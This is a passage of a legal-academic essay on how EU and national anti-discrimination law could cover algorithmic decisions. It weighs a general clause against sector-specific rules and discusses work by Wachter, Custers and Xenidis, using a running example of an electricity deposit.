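Lawmakers could limit the clause to decisions with serious consequences. Article 22 of the GDPR similarly restricts fully automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The electricity deposit would probably qualify, and most targeted advertising would not. But small disadvantages can add up. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, notes that paying 10% extra for a T-shirt may not matter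 much, but it could become a problem if the same groups pay more everywhere. A court would miss this cumulative effect if it applied the threshold to each purchase separately.

### What the EU can do

Article 19 of the EU's Treaty lists six grounds and requires unanimity, so it gives the EU no basis for a general clause. Even extending protection on those six grounds to more areas has proved difficult. In 2008 the European Commission proposed a directive against discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation in social protection, education, and goods and services, including housing.

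The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, but kept it after objections from the European Parliament and most member states. In November 2025, after more than 17 years of talks, three delegations still had general reservations, according to the Council of the EU's progress report, *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle of equal treatment* (2025). Agence Europe's *Persistent deadlock in EU Council on proposed ‘anti-discrimination’ directive* identifies them as Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency in the second half of 2026, made reaching an agreement one of its aims, according to EPR's *Irish Presidency to Promote Employment of Persons with Disabilities*.

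A smaller group of states could go ahead alone, and SIEPS's *The EU’s Horizontal Equal Treatment Directive* calls this a legitimate alternative after so many failed attempts. The group would still be limited to the same grounds.

The directive would help Alice only because the company happens to use birth years. It would extend the ban on age discrimination to goods and services, so the company would have to defend that choice. If the company used a letter in the house number instead, the directive would no longer help her.

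The negotiations also show how contentious open justification can be. The draft directive has a provision on permissible differences of treatment by age, and one delegation wants to extend it to all four grounds. The Council of the EU reports that several other delegations had reservations and asked for concrete proposals and justifications. A national legislature debating the general clause could expect a similar dispute, at least if the clause replaced existing exemptions rather than supplementing them.

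The EU's AI Act has a different legal basis and is not limited to the six grounds. Since February 2025, it has banned some kinds of social scoring by companies and public bodies, whether or not the people affected belong to a protected group. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to their behaviour.

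Alice could argue that her car has nothing to do with her electricity bills. The company could reply that it sorted her once, using three facts, and never tracked her behaviour. The outcome is uncertain, and the ban looks even less likely to apply to most ordinary price differences.

The Act also has rules for high-risk systems, including some that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. Systems that price car insurance are not included. The rules mostly require developers and users to take steps such as checking training data for bias. They can lead to more carefully built models, but they do not give Alice a general right to have a court weigh the reasons for her deposit.

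### General clause or sector-specific rules?

In a 2020 article written alone, Zuiderveen Borgesius argued instead for a sector-by-sector approach, because algorithms have too many uses for one set of rules. He compares them to the industrial revolution, which led to separate laws on work safety, consumer protection and the environment. For each sector, he wants lawmakers to ask which rules already apply and why, what risks algorithms bring, and whether they undermine the rules' purposes. The risks differ widely between sectors, since a wrong prediction may put an innocent person in jail in criminal justice but usually only produces a badly targeted ad in advertising.

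He takes the same position in his 2026 slides. He recommends strictly enforcing current law in the short term and suggests that sector-specific rules may be needed later. The slides do not mention a general clause.

The two positions are formally compatible. The joint article says which kind of general law would be best if lawmakers choose one, and it also opposes a general equal treatment law for AI. A country could adopt rules for particular sectors and keep a general clause for everything else. But under the general clause, judges decide what is fair case by case and companies learn the answer afterwards, whereas under sector-specific rules the legislature decides in advance. The more fairness depends on the sector, the harder it is for judges to apply an open justification, because they would have to understand insurance in one case and policing in the next.

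Lawmakers who want every household to have electricity could write a specific rule for deposits. The rule could cap deposits at two months' bills, allow them only for customers who have fallen behind on payments before, and require the company to return them after a year of punctual payment. Alice would then pay no deposit, and no court would have to decide whether the drivers of one car model resemble an ethnic minority. The same rule would not suit insurers, because charging more for higher risks is part of their business. The danger in insurance is that companies divide customers so finely that some can no longer afford cover.

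Such rules depend on lawmakers knowing about the problem. The Dutch consumers' association wrote about the insurers' use of house numbers in 2017, and a legislature would probably not have banned the practice before anyone had noticed it. A customer who discovers another such criterion would need the general clause, because her sector would not yet have a rule against it.

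## How other scholars have used and answered the article

Sandra Wachter and Bart Custers both build on the article, but they cite it far more than they debate it. In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, draws on the 2020 draft for the distinction between open, closed and hybrid lists, the Dutch house-number example, and the idea that courts may one day treat poverty as a suspect ground. Custers, a professor of law and data science at Leiden, repeats the article's arguments for an extendable list and agrees with them. Neither discusses the open justification, the other half of the proposal. Wachter does, however, give reasons to doubt that an extendable list would help Group 2, and Custers shows how many countries already have one.

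### Would an algorithmic group get onto the list?

Some of the groups that Wachter calls algorithmic are easy to understand, such as dog owners and video gamers. Others make no sense to people, because the software may sort by pixels in a photo or by mouse movements. Sometimes the data are familiar but the boundary between groups is hard to understand, as when a program clusters people by how often they use certain words on social media.

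Wachter argues that a new ground can enter an open or hybrid list only if it is comparable to the grounds already there. She draws four features that protected groups tend to have from the literature on discrimination, and finds that algorithmic groups usually lack them. Owning a dog, for example, is neither a fixed trait like ethnicity nor a choice as fundamental as religion. Dog owners also have no history of oppression, and a group that lasts only until the next software update does not exist long enough to develop one. Most algorithmic groups also lack social salience, meaning that society does not think of their members as a group or have a word for them.

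The remaining feature is irrelevance. One reason to make race a protected ground is that it has nothing to do with whether someone deserves a loan. But software can find correlations where people see no connection. If people who like the colour green repay their loans more often, liking green becomes relevant, and a law that banned only irrelevant criteria would let lenders use anything that predicts repayment.

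The social salience test is less firm than the others. Wachter herself mentions a US law that bans employers and health insurers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, although people with a risky gene are not a recognised social group. Article 21 of the EU Charter also lists genetic features. A judge applying Article 21 would have at least one benchmark for a trait that nobody can see and that people may not know they have. That could help someone whom recruitment software rejects because of her eye movements, but it would do little for someone who is disadvantaged because her house number contains a letter.

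The case law is a weaker part of Wachter's argument. She relies on *Chacón Navas*, *Coleman*, *Kaltoft* and *Parris*, all of which interpret Directive 2000/78, whose list of protected grounds is exhaustive. The Court's refusal to add obesity to that list does not show how it would interpret the Charter's list, which begins "any ground such as". In *Kaltoft*, the Court held that the dismissal fell outside EU law, so the Charter did not apply and the Court did not have to interpret its list.

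The European Court of Human Rights provides better evidence, because it works with a semi-closed list and has added HIV status to it, which shows that judges do extend such lists. But people with HIV had faced prejudice for decades, which makes them very different from drivers of one car model born between 1981 and 1987. The argument from comparability therefore still stands, but the cases do little to support it.

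It rules out a claim by Group 2 only if the proposal requires a new ground to resemble the listed ones before anyone can sue. On the looser reading of the proposal, the group can still have its claim heard.

### Artificial immutability

Wachter nevertheless thinks that algorithmic groups deserve protection, because their members suffer the same harm as members of protected groups. They miss out on jobs, loans and education, and they can do nothing about it. In her view, decision criteria should let people plan their lives, so the criteria must be stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and connected to the decision by evidence or at least intuition. A pupil who knows that a university looks at grades can study harder, but a borrower has no similar option if a bank rejects her for how fast she scrolls through its website, which is in practice as fixed a trait as her age.

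Wachter calls this artificial immutability and gives five sources of it:

1. Opacity: people do not know which group they are in or what defines it.
2. Vagueness: they get some information, but too little to act on. A bank may disclose that it considers online behaviour without explaining what good behaviour looks like.
3. Instability: the criteria change as the system learns from new data.
4. Involuntariness and invisibility: the system uses things people do not control or notice, such as their heartbeat or clicking patterns.
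5. Lack of a social concept: the group corresponds to nothing that people have a name for.

Disclosure removes only some of these obstacles. An applicant who learns that a recruiter tracks eye movements still cannot control how her eyes move. Wachter therefore wants the law to take into account whether people can control a criterion, as well as whether they know about it.

Alice does not know why the electricity company wants a €1,000 deposit from her, and the reason may change next year. If the company told her, she could sell her car or move house, but she could not change her year of birth. A court would then have to decide whether it is reasonable to expect someone to move to get a smaller deposit. The theory does not answer that question. Wachter says it establishes only a lack of control and leaves open whether a company may be justified in using the criterion anyway.

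Human decisions can be opaque and vague too, which is a difficulty for the theory. An employer who rejects an applicant for not fitting in with the team gives her just as little that she can act on. If every undisclosed criterion counts as immutable, the theory covers many ordinary decisions and must rely almost entirely on the justification to separate the fair ones from the unfair.

Here Wachter's position is close to that of Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius. She would combine her theory with a "right to reasonable inferences", which she developed with Brent Mittelstadt. A company would have to show in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for a prediction, why the prediction is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. People could also challenge the result afterwards.

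Wachter's version differs from an open justification mainly in timing. Under a general clause, Alice has to suspect something and go to court before the company has to explain itself. Under Wachter's version, the company has to explain itself before it charges anyone. This better addresses the problem that customers see only their own bills, provided that some authority reads the explanations.

### What European constitutions list

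Wachter worries about whether courts would extend a list of protected grounds. In *Reconsidering discrimination grounds in the data economy*, Custers (2023) counted the countries with a list that courts could extend. He read the equality provisions of all 27 EU member states' constitutions in English translation, grouped the grounds into 15 categories, and classified each list as exhaustive or non-exhaustive. He treated a list as non-exhaustive if it gave its grounds as examples or ended with a phrase such as "or other status", and he put provisions with no list in the same class.

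| Wording of the constitution | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive list | 13 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania |
| List that ends with an open phrase | 11 | Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, Hungary, Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
| No list | 3 | Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg |

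The constitutions of Bulgaria and Slovakia each list 12 protected grounds, while those of Belgium and Denmark list only two. The average is seven. Religion, gender and race are the most common grounds, and sexual orientation, age and health are the least common. According to Custers, about half of the constitutions mention wealth or social status. Custers cites Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who suggest that socioeconomic status could become a suspect ground.

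So the semi-closed list is already common, and poverty is a much less unusual protected ground than the EU directives suggest. The figures also make it harder to claim that legislatures know which grounds belong on a list, since no two legislatures seem to agree on the grounds.

But the division into 13 and 14 is less precise than it appears. Article 32 of the Polish constitution forbids discrimination "for any reason whatsoever", which is hard to describe as exhaustive. Germany's Basic Law has a closed list, but the same article also guarantees everyone equality before the law, much as the EU Charter combines Article 20 with Article 21. A German whose characteristic is not on the list can still invoke that general guarantee against the state.

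Custers also left out statutes and case law, for practical reasons and because constitutions offer the highest level of protection. For private companies, however, statutes usually matter more. The table places the Netherlands among the countries with open lists of protected grounds, yet Dutch insurers could still charge customers more for having a letter in their house number. The study therefore shows that countries can adopt open lists, but not that people are better off in the countries that have them.

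### From characteristics to harm

Custers then restates the four arguments for extendable lists but changes one of them, that such lists let the law focus on equal treatment. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius see almost no moral content in a right to equal treatment, whereas Custers describes it as a positive approach centred on equal opportunities, which is a much more ambitious aim.

He agrees that extendable lists are best but considers any list insufficient, because lists of grounds are never complete, companies can get around them with proxies, and adding more grounds may dilute the protection of each. He compares a ground to a proxy, because it stands in for the unfairness that the law is meant to prevent. Like other proxies, it is inexact, covering some harmless decisions and missing some harmful ones.

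Drawing on Martha Fineman and Tanya Krupiy, Custers therefore wants more attention to people's vulnerability. Fineman proposes looking at people's position in social and institutional relationships instead of their protected characteristics. Krupiy has developed a test under which an algorithm discriminates if, among other things, it creates an unequal relationship between people and so keeps some from opportunities. In the boldest version of Custers's reform, anyone who interferes with equal opportunities would be liable, as in the law on wrongful damage. Courts would decide case by case what is fair, for example whether a taxi app may raise the fare because a customer's phone battery is running low.

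That version goes too far as it stands. An employer who hires one of ten applicants affects the opportunities of the other nine, so the rule needs criteria for when that is wrong. Custers leaves these to the courts and to future research in law, ethics and social science. For now, a company setting its prices would get less guidance from such a rule than from the general clause, which comes with examples.

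Custers makes a more modest and more useful suggestion. He writes that the open phrase at the end of a list of protected grounds should mean a characteristic similar to the listed ones, not "any other characteristic", and that the legislature could add that similarity includes "similar harm or unfairness". He presents himself as agreeing with Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, but his suggestion is narrower than their model list, which ends with "any other ground".

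The wording may also be an improvement. Alice has no claim if the test is resemblance between characteristics, because a car model is nothing like ethnicity. Under a test of harm, she can argue that a household without €1,000 goes without electricity, which is as bad for her as if the company had rejected her for her religion. Someone who pays fifty cents more for a T-shirt because of her browser could not argue this, so the wording would filter out many trivial complaints that the article's own version does not.

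Custers later presented the argument to Dutch readers in *Discriminatiegronden in het digitale tijdperk* (2024), an essay for a collection on the constitution and new technology published by the Dutch interior ministry. He asks whether Article 1 of the Dutch constitution is still up to date, repeats the four arguments, and again supports combining extendable lists with attention to vulnerability. Article 1 already ends with an open phrase, so the Dutch legislature would have little to change to follow his advice on extendable lists.

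### Reinterpreting the law that already exists

In *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination*, Xenidis (2021) argues that courts can do more with current law, in which case legislatures may not need to act. Xenidis does not cite the draft, so the paper is an alternative to the proposal rather than a reply to it.

Part of Xenidis's plan concerns combinations of grounds. Xenidis describes an experiment in which researchers placed job advertisements on Facebook, all with the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, Facebook showed supermarket cashier jobs to an audience that was 85% female, and lumberjack jobs to one that was 90% male and 72% white. Two of the EU directives mention in their preambles that women are often victims of "multiple discrimination". Xenidis wants the Court of Justice to build on that remark and accept claims based on several grounds together, even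 where no ground would succeed alone. The Court would have to abandon *Parris*, and a preamble is weak support for doing so. A 2017 draft of the stalled equal treatment directive would have put the rule in binding text.

To deal with proxies, Xenidis proposes looking at how a system classifies people, whatever their actual identity. Under this approach, if a model labels some job seekers as disabled and gives them worse scores, that would be direct discrimination even when the label is wrong. In *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, a report for the European Commission, Gerards and Xenidis (2021) give the example of a profiling system that treats someone as disabled after they look up wheelchair-accessible restaurants for a partner.

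Xenidis also relies on *Feryn* (2008), in which the Court found direct discrimination in an employer's public statement that he would not hire immigrants, although no rejected applicant had come forward. By analogy, a skewed system for distributing job advertisements could be unlawful without an identified victim. This would help people who cannot see how an algorithm has sorted them. However, the employer in *Feryn* had announced his policy, whereas somebody would have to run an experiment like the one on Facebook to discover that an advertising system is skewed.

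These interpretations could help Proxy Group 1, but Group 2 has no link to any protected ground or combination of grounds. For such groups, Xenidis turns to the open list in Article 21 of the Charter, because algorithms may create new disadvantaged groups over time. If insurers charge more to people who sleep badly and exercise little, those people become poorer, and later models may count their poverty as a further risk.

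Wachter expects most algorithmic groups to dissolve before they accumulate a history of disadvantage, whereas Xenidis expects some of them to become fixed. Both could be right about different groups. People keep their sleep and exercise habits for years, whichever company they deal with, while Group 2 exists only in one electricity company's records.

Xenidis acknowledges two obstacles: the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and the Court has so far been unwilling to use Article 21 to widen the directives. In its 2025 ruling on Danish housing, the Court interpreted ethnic origin more broadly but did not add a protected ground.

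Gerards and Xenidis finished their report in October 2020, four months after the conference that discussed the draft article. They say the EU could add grounds to its legislation or open up its closed system, and suggest that a broad reading of Article 21 could help. Gerards, who co-wrote both works, evidently sees reinterpretation and new legislation as compatible. Judges can try reinterpretation now, without waiting for a parliament to pass a general clause.

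The two works do differ on justification. Gerards and Xenidis ask when a proxy is so close to a protected ground that using it amounts to direct discrimination, and mention overlaps of 80% or 90%. Proxy Group 1 has such an overlap, since 90% of its members have dark skin. If that is enough for direct discrimination, the company can rely only on the few exemptions in the Racial Equality Directive and almost certainly loses. Otherwise, it may argue that its deposit is a proportionate way to limit bad debt.

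Gerards and Xenidis warn that courts may treat algorithmic cases as indirect discrimination by default, which would apply the open-ended justification test to more cases and reduce legal certainty. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius accept that uncertainty for criteria that no existing law covers. A company that uses a close proxy for ethnicity would have an incentive to claim that no existing law covers its criterion.
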